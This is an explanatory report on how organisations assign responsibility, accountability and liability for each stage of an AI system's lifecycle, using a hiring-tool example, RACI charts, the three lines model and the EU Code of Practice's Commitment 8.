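# Assigning Named Responsibility for Each Stage of an AI System's Lifecycle

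## Lifecycle stages and what it means to own one

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's lifecycle has several stages, from data collection to shutdown. Different people, often at different companies, do the work at each stage. Assigning responsibility means deciding, for every stage, who does the work, who answers for the result and who pays if the system harms somebody. Managers do this through charts and job descriptions, and legislators do it through legal categories. If nobody has assigned responsibility, courts sometimes do so years later.

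Suppose that a lab trains a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, and other firms build their own systems on it. A software vendor trains the model further on past hiring records so that it ranks job applicants. A retailer buys the resulting tool and uses it to choose whom to interview for work in its shops. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), different developers sometimes carry out different stages of building one system.

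### From data to retirement

Data sourcing produces a dataset. Developers and data workers collect raw material, remove duplicates and harmful text, and format the rest so a model can learn from it. The training team needs the dataset and a record of where it came from and what the data team removed, because choices made at this stage have effects much later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the selection of training data greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave.

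In training, the lab's engineers adjust the model's numerical parameters until it fits the data. They usually do this more than once. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes developers running training many times with different settings, comparing the results and picking the "best" model by a metric they chose themselves. Whoever builds on the model needs to know that metric and which uses the lab never checked.

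Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change how it behaves. The lab does some before release, and the vendor does more with its hiring records. The testers who receive the adapted model need a statement of its intended use and a list of the data used to train it, so that they can test it on different data.

Testing identifies a system's error rates and limits. The EU AI Act defines "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation of a system before it goes on the market, according to the current wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The people who use the system need test results they can act on, above all which applicants and jobs the tests covered.

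At deployment, the retailer connects the tool to its recruitment software and its managers begin to read the rankings. This stage also produces the records that monitoring needs to start. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour in use with its behaviour in testing, and collecting complaints. Some findings will call for a repair or a halt, and they are of little use unless they reach someone with the authority to order one.

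Retirement takes the system out of use. The Act distinguishes recall, which gets a system back from its users or disables it, from withdrawal, which keeps it from reaching further customers. A vendor that only withdraws a faulty ranking tool leaves the retailer's existing copy in use.

The real order is looser than this. Developers cycle between training and testing until the model clears a threshold they have set, and a finding from monitoring can send the vendor back to fine-tuning. Each point where one stage's output passes to the people responsible for the next is a handover. One thing that could go wrong at each handover in the hiring case:

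| Handover | Between whom | A failure that could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Data sourcing to training | Two teams at the lab | A filter for low-quality text also removes most writing by non-native speakers, and nobody tells the training team. |
| Training to fine-tuning | Lab to vendor | The lab never tested the model on judging people. The vendor assumes that it did. |
| Fine-tuning to testing | Two teams at the vendor | The testers reuse the hiring records from fine-tuning, so the tool scores well by repeating old decisions. |
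| Testing to deployment | Vendor to retailer | The vendor tested the tool on applicants for office jobs. The retailer uses it for shop staff. |
| Deployment to monitoring | Retailer and vendor | Each company expects the other to watch for errors. |
| Monitoring to retirement | Vendor to retailer | The vendor finds a fault and stops selling the tool. Nobody has the job of switching off the retailer's copy. |

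Some of these would be unowned failures, meaning failures in a task or handover that nobody had assigned to a person or organisation. Others might be mistakes by an owner, for example if the vendor's test plan had named a tester to keep the two sets of records apart.

### Doing the work, answering for it, paying for it

Everyday speech uses "responsible" to cover responsibility, accountability and liability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability. A person is responsible for a task when they do the work, and several people can share that responsibility. A person is accountable when they must answer for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson draws nearly the same distinction in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), where responsibility means contributing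 to an outcome and accountability means having to answer for it or face sanctions. A liable person or company must by law pay for a harm or be punished for it, and may have done nothing wrong. Under strict liability, as Cooper and colleagues point out, victims can get compensation without showing that anyone was at fault.

The engineer who fine-tuned the ranking model is responsible for that work, and the head of product who signed off the release is accountable for it. If a rejected applicant wins a discrimination claim, a court might order the vendor or the retailer to pay, and the engineer and the head of product may not have to pay anything.

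Accountability also requires somebody to answer to. Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question them, judge them and possibly impose sanctions. So naming an accountable person does not settle whom they must answer to. The vendor's head of product may answer to the vendor's board for every release and still owe the rejected applicant no explanation.

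An accountable owner is the one named person who must answer for an outcome and has the authority to approve or stop the work. A manager who must answer for a release she had no power to stop is there to take the blame. An executive who could stop it has no reason to use that power if nobody will ever question him about the outcome. Many organisations record the role in a RACI chart, which marks who is Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed for each task.

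The EU AI Act instead classifies people and organisations by their role in the market. A provider is any person, company or public body that develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. In the hiring case, the lab is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the ranking tool and the retailer is the deployer. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for systems that the Act classes as high-risk but did not change either definition.

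These categories usually refer to organisations, so a company can know that it is the provider and still have no named person accountable for testing. The Act's list of "operators" also has gaps early in the lifecycle. It covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but not firms that only gather or label data.

### The problem of many hands

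In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected two common answers, blaming whoever sits at the top and blaming the whole group, and argued for personal responsibility that depends on what each official caused and whether they acted willingly.

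His 2014 article explains the problems with those answers. A leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for anyone else often ends there. If only the organisation is to blame, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson thinks investigators can find more individual responsibility than they expect if they describe the failure narrowly. For example, they may be able to identify who skipped the usual precautions when drilling a well, even if no one person caused the whole oil spill. Ignorance does not easily excuse an executive either, because some patterns of error are common enough that any competent official should expect them.

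The harm from a large failure can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults. Thompson proposes naming specific overseers after a failure to monitor the organisation's structure and change it, so that next time there is someone to blame. He concedes the irony that this adds to the number of people who share responsibility. He illustrates the idea with three official investigations, including the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to blame individuals and wrote that "information was not shared". That sentence does not identify whose office to redesign. The cases make the proposal plausible but do not test whether organisations with named overseers fail less often.

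Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which lists it as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisited the barriers for machine learning in a 2022 paper. They argue that the problem of many hands has grown worse because developers now reuse whole models as well as code. When a vendor's tool contains a model built by many people at a lab and the tool harms someone, it may be unclear whether the lab failed to state the model's limits or the vendor failed to check them. They still regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet, and they recommend audits at each stage instead of a single audit at the end.

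Nissenbaum calls "bugs" a barrier to accountability because people treat errors as natural hazards for which nobody is responsible. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since every statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its makers can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%, and if accuracy falls in use, they can call that a bug too.

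Another barrier is blaming the computer. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, which responded to evidence of racial bias in its criminal risk-assessment tool by pointing out that different definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where firms claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim liability for it in the licence terms. Some vendors also cite trade secrecy to refuse access to independent auditors, which makes the other barriers harder to remove.

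### An unassigned task and a responsibility gap

When people complain that "nobody is responsible" for an AI system, they may mean that nobody was assigned the task. For example, there may be no contract or chart listing who should monitor a ranking tool after launch. An organisation can fix this by giving someone the job, along with the time and authority to do it.

The complaint may also be the philosophical one that nobody can fairly take the blame for what a learning machine does, however carefully the organisation has divided the work. Andreas Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, so people answer for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose otherwise. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from maker to operator by specifying what the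 machine will do. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator answers for the consequences, and if it does not, the manufacturer does. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because no manual can specify behaviour the machine has yet to learn. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Since nobody could have predicted this, Matthias concludes that blaming either the maker or the operator would be unjust.

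The argument is strongest for machines like the lift. A vendor whose tool stays fixed after release can at least test what it sells, though Matthias would add that tests reveal a neural network's knowledge only indirectly. He also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point. It is the main point for anyone deciding who should own a stage, because an accountable owner answers for the decision to release, and a person made that decision with whatever evidence was then available.

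Thompson's remark about executives also applies here. The vendor could not have foreseen that its tool would rank one particular applicant last, but it could have foreseen that a model fine-tuned on old hiring decisions might repeat them. Matthias offers a partial reply, arguing that statistical knowledge of a machine's performance does not rule out individual errors and so does not settle the question of responsibility. That seems right about blame for a single error, but it does not address who should have checked the error rate before release.

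Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability. The other three are people's inability to explain decisions they reached with opaque tools, citizens' inability to get explanations from public agencies, and designers' and users' failure to recognise or act on their duties. They also argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, through the problem of many hands. If so, some of the problem attributed to learning machines is an older organisational one that better assignment of tasks would reduce.

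*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that the responsibility gap is illusory because current AI systems cannot respond to norms and so cannot bear any responsibility, which stays entirely with designers, deployers and operators. But Matthias never proposed blaming the machine. He claimed that the humans lack control, and showing that the machine cannot be blamed does not give them control.

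Both complaints could apply to the same autonomous agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI that causes harm and has no identifiable human owner, perhaps because people kept relying on it after its owner had gone. Someone could have appointed a successor so that the AI was not left without an owner, but once the harm has occurred, there may be nobody to answer for it.

### Kinds of evidence

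Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, put the number of academic papers on AI governance at more than 8,000 by the end of 2025, and remark that work from ethics and law rarely engages with empirical methods of evaluation. The evidence on who owns which stage is correspondingly uneven. Frameworks and legal texts are plentiful, but they set out how the work is meant to be divided, not whether anyone divides it that way. Company documents show what a firm will commit to in public. Auditors can count what is missing from model cards, the short documents that developers publish with a model to state its maker, uses, test results and limits, but cannot see what the developer did in private. In surveys and interviews, staff report who they believe owns a task, and two colleagues may well disagree. Experiments can isolate the effect of naming a person, usually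 in settings much simpler than a company. Official inquiries reconstruct failures in detail, but only those grave enough to prompt an inquiry. A court ruling settles who pays in one dispute under one country's law.

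## Responsibility charts and the single accountable person

Companies often settle who owns what internally with a RACI chart, a grid with a row for each task and a column for each role. Each cell holds a letter or stays blank. R marks whoever does the task. A marks the one person who answers for it and can approve or veto it. People marked C must give their advice before the decision, and people marked I hear about it afterwards. The method comes from project management and, according to Project Smart's *RACI Matrix*, has been around since the 1950s.

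### Building a chart

*Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, by Smith and Erwin, gives managers a five-step procedure. They choose a process that will not change soon and breaks down into roughly 10 to 25 activities. They list those activities, starting each with a verb such as "approve" or "monitor", and leave out vague ones such as "attend meetings". Next they list the roles, which may include suppliers and customers. They fill in the cells, starting with the Rs, then the A, then the Cs and Is. Finally they send the chart to everyone listed on it who missed the meeting, and correct it.

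Then they check each row. If a row has no R, everyone is waiting to approve, advise or be informed, and nobody starts the work. If it has no A, nobody faces any consequence when the job is left undone. Smith and Erwin's first rule is that every row must have "one, but only one" A. They allow several Rs but suggest splitting a task that has many. The *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* from the project office at the University of California, San Francisco is stricter and discourages more than one R per row. The managers also check each column. Someone with too many As may need to pass some to more junior staff, and someone with no blank cells may be involved in too much.

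Smith and Erwin prefer charts that list roles rather than personal names, so that a chart stays valid even if every post is filled by someone new. But an accountable owner has to be a particular person, so a company that follows their advice also needs a list of who currently holds each role.

### A chart for the hiring tool

The chart for the hiring tool's vendor might look like this. "Counsel" is the vendor's lawyer, and the last two columns are for outside companies.

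| Task | Product head | Model lead | Test lead | Support lead | Counsel | Lab | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License the past hiring records | A | C | | | R | | |
| Handover: check which uses the lab tested | I | A | R | | | C | |
| Fine-tune the model | I | A, R | I | | | | |
| Handover: set aside records for testing | | I | A, R | | | | |
| Test error rates by applicant group and job | I | C | A, R | | C | | |
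| Approve or stop the release | A, R | C | C | I | C | | I |
| Handover: match the tests to each customer's jobs | I | | R | A | | | C |
| Monitor rankings and complaints | I | | C | A, R | | | R |
| Handover: decide on a repair or halt after an alarm | A | C | C | R | | | I |
| Retest when the lab updates its model | I | C | A, R | | | C | I |
| Handover: switch off every customer's copy | A | | | R | C | | R |

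Charts tend to list what each team produces and to leave out the points where work changes hands. Without the five handover rows, this chart would still look complete, and every remaining row would still have its A and its R. Four of the handover rows guard against an untested use, a test on reused records, a test on the wrong jobs and a faulty copy left running. The other seven rows guard against these failures:

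| Missing row | What could then happen |
|---|---|
| License the past hiring records | A former client supplied its records for another purpose, and the vendor finds out after release. |
| Fine-tune the model | Two engineers each train a version, and nobody can say which one customers received. |
| Test error rates by applicant group and job | Overall accuracy is good, but the tool ranks older applicants too low. |
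| Approve or stop the release | The tool goes live on the date the sales team promised, because refusing was nobody's job. |
| Monitor rankings and complaints | Rejected applicants write to the retailer, and the vendor never sees the letters. |
| Decide on a repair or halt after an alarm | Support staff report a fault and keep the tool running while they wait for an answer. |
| Retest when the lab updates its model | The rankings change although the vendor changed nothing. |

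The product head appears in ten of the eleven rows, and in six of them she is only informed. A reviewer following Smith and Erwin would ask whether she needs all six notices, since people who receive too many tend to stop reading them.

The last row of the chart is the weakest because the product head has the A for switching off every copy, but the copies run on other companies' computers, where she has no authority. She can fulfill that role only if the sales contract lets the vendor disable the tool remotely, or obliges the retailer to switch it off and confirm that it has. The retailer's R for monitoring also depends on a contract, because the vendor needs to learn whom the shops actually hired. The retailer should have its own chart, with someone accountable for how far its managers rely on the rankings. If both charts have a row for the same handover, the two companies have to agree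 which one holds the A.

The two formal checks also miss conflicts of interest. If the model lead were the accountable person for fine-tuning, testing and release, every row would pass even though he would be approving his own work. Large firms often deal with this through a three lines model, which separates the people who take risks, those who challenge them, and internal audit.

### The directly responsible individual

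Apple has a simpler practice of naming one "directly responsible individual", or DRI, who must see a project or task through. The account in *How Apple works* (Lashinsky, 2011) draws on dozens of interviews, mostly with people who would not speak on the record. According to one former employee, an effective meeting at Apple produces a list of actions with a DRI's name beside each. Someone looking for the right contact on a project asks who the DRI is.

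The software company GitLab has adopted the idea. Its published rules, *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, merge the R and the A into one role and keep the C and the I. The DRI does not have to do all the work but must get it done or find people who can. This suits a product feature but is riskier for the hiring tool, where the person who trains the model should not be the only one who decides that it is fit to sell. GitLab lets someone other than the DRI make the final decision in some cases, such as when an initiative involves three or more functions or could seriously harm the business or its reputation. Releasing a tool that ranks job applicants would probably meet several of GitLab's criteria.

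GitLab also holds that DRIs "do not owe anyone an explanation for their decisions", reasoning that people who must justify every choice to every colleague start hiding their projects. That is a fair worry about debate before a decision, but accountability in Bovens's sense includes a duty to explain oneself to somebody. Both concerns are met if the owner can decide without persuading her colleagues but must later explain the decision to a board, an auditor or a regulator. GitLab's rule would need this requirement before it could work for AI releases that affect outsiders.

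### Objections to having one A

An owner may have the A without the power to match. Lashinsky found that the executive in charge of Apple's online store had no authority over the photographs on the site, and that the head of its retail shops did not control their stock. Apple regarded this as healthy specialisation, and for photographs it may be. A test lead who answers for error rates while somebody else sets her budget and deadline is in a worse position. Smith and Erwin say that authority must accompany accountability. One way to apply this is to ask whether the owner can delay the release and pay for further tests without permission. If she cannot, the A belongs with whoever can give that permission. Smith and Erwin also want the A at the lowest feasible level, which conflicts with the first rule in a company where junior staff control no money. Taken far enough, the first rule would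 give every A to the chief executive, and the chart would only show that the person at the top is to blame, which is one of the answers Thompson rejected.

Some organisations give the A to a group. GitLab's *Decision-making process* requires a product manager, a designer and an engineering manager all to approve certain launches. There is a good case for this, since each of them can spot problems the others would miss. But each may also assume another has checked the difficult part. A chart can keep the three vetoes and still have only one A per row if design, engineering and product approval each get their own row. A further row then makes one person accountable for confirming that all three approvals are in place before launch.

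The owner may also become a scapegoat. Scott Forstall was the DRI for Siri and Apple's maps, according to Fortune's *Inside Apple's major shakeup* (2012), and he lost his post after the faulty maps launch. GitLab cites the case to show that a DRI usually "takes the fall". Fortune's writer had also heard that Forstall refused to sign the company's letter of apology, so it is hard to tell whether he went because of the maps or the letter. Firing one person can end the search for what went wrong, and colleagues who see it may avoid owning anything risky. A chart offers some protection because it also records who did the work and whose advice the owner had to seek, so an investigator can ask what each of them knew. This helps only if the owner had real control. An owner without it is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she could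 hardly influence.

Finally, charts go out of date. Smith and Erwin call this "drift" and list symptoms such as people blaming each other for unfinished work or taking no action because they are unsure. They advise managers to revisit the chart periodically. An AI system's chart may also go out of date because the lab replaces the underlying model, even if the vendor's staff and their titles stay the same. It would be safer to review the chart on fixed dates and also whenever the model changes, an owner leaves or a new customer signs up. The chart needs a row for its own upkeep so that someone is accountable for these reviews.

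### Versions for AI systems

In *HADA*, Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025) drew up a RACI chart for a model that decides on bank loans. HADA is software that gives each person involved, from the chief credit officer to the customer, an AI agent they can use to question or change the model. Each of the chart's eight rows has exactly one A (accountable) and at least one R (responsible). No row covers data sourcing, monitoring or shutdown.

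The chart also conflicts with the paper's list of powers. The chart makes the business manager accountable for approving a new version of the model and marks the chief credit officer only as informed, but the list gives the chief credit officer final sign-off on new deployments. If a bad version went live, each of them could cite part of the paper to argue that the other was responsible.

In the story the two researchers scripted to test the system, a data scientist adds applicants' postcodes to the model because this reduces losses. After the new version goes live, a customer complains about the questionable data, and the ethics manager removes the postcodes. She already had the power to reject new data fields, but the chart has a row only for handling ethics concerns and none for checking data before release. A row for that check would have given her a reason to look earlier. The trial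 consisted of five such scenarios in a simulated bank, using a public dataset of 614 loan applications. It showed that each person could do what the design promised, but it is little evidence that a real bank would make fewer mistakes with the chart.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists roles for an AI system in *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*. A product manager looks after the system throughout its life, including its lawful retirement. A development team collects the data and builds, tests and deploys the model. "Implementers" use its output to make decisions, compliance staff check that everyone follows the law, and senior management has overall responsibility. The list covers retirement, which the HADA chart omits, but it has one team both build and test the model and gives overall responsibility to a group rather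 than one person. The ICO wrote the list to help organisations explain decisions to the people affected, so it is not a full division of labour.

The ICO is firmer about systems that a company buys from a vendor. The data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, keeps the primary responsibility for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation. In the hiring case the controller would probably be the retailer, which could not meet that responsibility just by referring a rejected applicant to the vendor.

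*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), a set of training materials for engineers and ethics reviewers, suggests 119 measures, six of which concern assigning responsibility. Under these measures, an organisation should document who owns decisions, approvals and incident response, and who watches for signs of harm and responds to them. It should define duties at operational, managerial and governance levels, build them into its testing and risk management, and have a procedure for settling disputes over who owns what. The "No gaps" measure is to maintain these assignments across system updates, handovers and organisational changes. This is the right requirement, but the measure does not include a method for meeting it. The vendor's handover rows are one possibility.

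Other guidance covers parts of the lifecycle that a developer's chart can overlook. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, and recommends defined roles for buying and integrating AI as well as for building it. AI Forum New Zealand's *Formalise AI Lifecycle Controls, Roles & Approval Gates* advises organisations to assign approval roles for every stage from planning to retirement.

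Two widely used standards also cover roles, in more general terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) lists its four functions as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under GOVERN 2.1, an organisation documents the roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, and makes them clear to its staff. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI to which companies can seek certification, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and communicate them within the organisation. Its controls also include dividing lifecycle responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. Neither standard requires a RACI chart or one accountable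 person per task, so a company could meet both while making a committee accountable for every task.

### When an AI agent does the work

RACI's designers assumed that people or departments would fill the cells. In the HADA chart, software is responsible (R) for each loan decision and the business manager is accountable (A). This makes sense as long as the manager can inspect and stop the decisions. But software has both the R and the A for creating work tickets. That row meets the requirement of one A per task but has no accountable owner, because nobody can call a program before a board or dismiss it. If a ticket about a faulty model never reaches the data scientist, the chart lists no person who should have noticed.

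*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives an agent the largest share of responsibility. It uses a variant of RACI called DACI (Driver, Approver, Contributor, Informed). In its example, a user tells an agent to phone someone and the agent mishears the command. The agent is the Driver, the user is the Approver, the manufacturer is a Contributor and the person who receives the call is Informed. The user bears some of the consequences for failing to notice the mistake, and the manufacturer may be liable if obvious flaws in its code led to serious harm.

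An agent has no money and no job to lose, so in practice its share of the responsibility falls on the user, the manufacturer or whoever suffered the harm, and the chart does not settle which. Mo and colleagues also describe two models that assign responsibility by cause, and these work better here. One requires a free choice made with actual knowledge of the facts, much as Matthias does. The other, for negligence, assigns responsibility to whoever caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. Any company that sells a voice-operated agent can foresee misheard commands, so the negligence test points to the manufacturer much more clearly than the label "Contributor" does. A chart divides the work beforehand, however, while a causal test can be applied only after something has happened.

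When an AI agent writes and tests a code change, it holds the R (responsible). A company's sign-off rule then gives the A (accountable) to an engineer, who must approve the change before it reaches customers. GitLab's launch rules, which are not specific to AI, show how such a rule could vary with risk. The product manager, designer and engineering manager normally have to record their approval in writing or with an emoji. For one type of launch, meant to protect the stability of GitLab's own site, the assigned engineer can go ahead on their own judgement and only has to inform the two managers. A recorded approval shows who accepted the change but not whether they read it. An engineer who receives fifty changes a day from an agent may approve them all without checking them properly. The company can respond by limiting how many changes one person approves, or by requiring a closer review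 of those that could do the most damage.

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Under the framework, humans stay accountable for what agents do. According to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, each agent should be tied to a human user or department that authorises its actions. The department option weakens the rule, because each person in the department may assume that a colleague is watching the agent. A company can fix this by naming one person in the department.

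The framework also addresses the engineer with fifty approvals. Mondaq's *Singapore's agentic AI framework* describes checkpoints where a human must approve an action. Their design accounts for automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Under the framework, companies should also divide duties among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and use contracts with outside firms to settle security, performance and data protection.

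*Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported the ministry's position in October that existing guidelines cover the risks of agentic AI while it reviews the safeguards. A month later, *Who answers for AI agents?* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that a minister had told Parliament that work on safeguards and standards for agents was still under way.

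### Do charts prevent failures?

No study described here shows that responsibility charts work. Smith and Erwin write that managers can often trace a substandard product to a fault in the chart, such as a missing task or a misplaced letter, but they offer no figures. They also count people's failure to do their assigned jobs as a fault in the chart, which makes the claim hard to disprove. Mo and colleagues work through a hypothetical phone call. Prégent and Grinbaum tried out their materials in pilot sessions and leave it to future work to test whether the training changes how people design systems. Most of the measures in Xia and colleagues' catalogue have yes-or-no answers, so an auditor could confirm that a company has defined its roles without learning whether anybody acts on them.

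Apple's record is mixed. Lashinsky reports that there is never any confusion there about who is responsible for what. But his article opens with the failure of MobileMe, an Apple email service that lost users' messages, and clear ownership did not prevent that or the faulty maps that came later. It may have sped up the response to MobileMe, since Steve Jobs replaced its head on the spot, but he could have done that in any company he ran.

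There is some evidence from outside AI that teams which write down their roles at the start perform better over time. It concerns how well teams work, so it is of little use for predicting rare accidents or problems with handovers between companies. Psychologists have also run experiments on how people decide when they expect to have to justify themselves, which are relevant to the accountable person (the A) but not to the chart's other roles. A direct test would randomly assign charts to some of a set of similar AI projects, then compare how many tasks nobody did with and without charts. The assignment would have to be random because companies that choose to draw up charts may already be more careful.

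## The three lines model and the EU Code of Practice

A responsibility chart does not stop people from approving their own work, and banks usually guard against that with the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could use the model.

The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks. The second line gives them expert help and challenges how they manage those risks. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. At the hiring tool's vendor, the model lead would have to manage the risk that the tool ranks older applicants too low. Compliance staff would question whether his tests could detect this. An internal auditor would later check whether the compliance staff had asked, and tell the board if they had not.

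The model's origins are unclear. Schuett thinks the first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

### Who sits in each line

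In the first line, the most senior person responsible is the executive in charge of research or product development, such as the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer. Mid-level managers below them answer for broad areas such as gaming or reinforcement learning. At a big technology company, the lowest level is the manager of a single AI product, or of the AI component in a product that is mostly something else. Schuett's example is the research lead for WaveNet, a speech generator inside Google Assistant. At a smaller research lab, the lowest level is the research lead, a senior researcher in charge of one project. Schuett advises against splitting the top job between two executives because this can dilute responsibility.

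The risk management team and the legal and compliance team make up the second line. The chief risk officer is the single point of accountability for the risk management process, and reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Company lawyers belong in the second line only if they advise, and those whose own job is to ensure compliance are in the first line. Schuett observed that risk teams at big technology companies mostly worried about lawsuits and reputation, and that smaller labs usually had no risk team. He would rather widen an existing team's remit than create a separate AI risk team, because a separate team might leave people unsure who covers what.

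Internal audit, led by a chief audit executive, reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Most members of that committee are part-time directors who depend on executives for information, so they need someone inside the company who does not work for those executives. The auditors can examine a model, its training data or the company's policies, and can hire outsiders to look for ways to misuse the model. They should also assess whether the three lines arrangement is working. A big technology company could give this job to some of its existing auditors, while a research lab would have to appoint at least one person.

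### Commitment 8

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a very similar structure. Signing is voluntary, and companies can follow the code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), these risks include major accidents, loss of control over an AI, and help with making weapons of mass destruction.

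The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. They warn that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) concerns who inside the company manages systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a company must define four responsibilities and allocate them, as suits its structure, among its board or another suitable independent body, its executives, its operational teams and, where they exist, internal and external assurance providers such as auditors. The Code presumes that a company has fulfilled the measure if it meets the conditions in this table, as appropriate to the risks of its models.

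| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it | Lighter rule for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more independent bodies | One board member may hold most of it |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or head of product, with operational managers below them | None |
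| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | At least one executive has the task |
| Assurance | Giving the board or another independent body an assessment of whether risk management is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit function or equivalent and outside help as appropriate | The board itself reviews risk management periodically |

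Ownership corresponds to Schuett's first line, support and monitoring to his second, and assurance to his third. Meeting the conditions is one way to fulfil Measure 8.1, so a company with a different structure can still argue that it complies.

The rule on the monitoring executive prevents a head of research from also serving as chief risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of criteria for grading companies' safety policies, includes a similar test that the executive who makes sure the risk process runs properly should not own the risks. The Code's text for smaller firms does not repeat the ban on the monitoring executive running research or product development. This omission is questionable, since a small lab with enough computing power might train a model as risky as a large company's.

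Under Commitment 4, a company must judge a model's risks and then decide whether to go ahead with it. This decision seems to fall under ownership, and so to the head of research or product, who probably wants the release most. The monitoring executive is independent, but Measure 8.1 does not give her a veto. She therefore answers for the process but is not an accountable owner of the release. A company could strengthen her position by letting her block a release until the board committee has heard the dispute.

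The text is also unclear about who assesses the risks. The owners manage the "assessment and mitigation processes", while the monitoring executive's duties include "conducting risk assessments". An owner and the monitoring executive could each think that assessing the risks is the other's job.

Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must see that everyone with one of the four responsibilities has enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, managers who act on internal reports, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if they reasonably believe the information is true.

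A company's Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk, must describe how it has allocated these responsibilities. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

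Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so fulfilling Measure 8.1 does not prove that a company complies. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, the Act allows companies to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards, which the EU publishes in its Official Journal, create a formal presumption of conformity.

### How to read Measure 8.1

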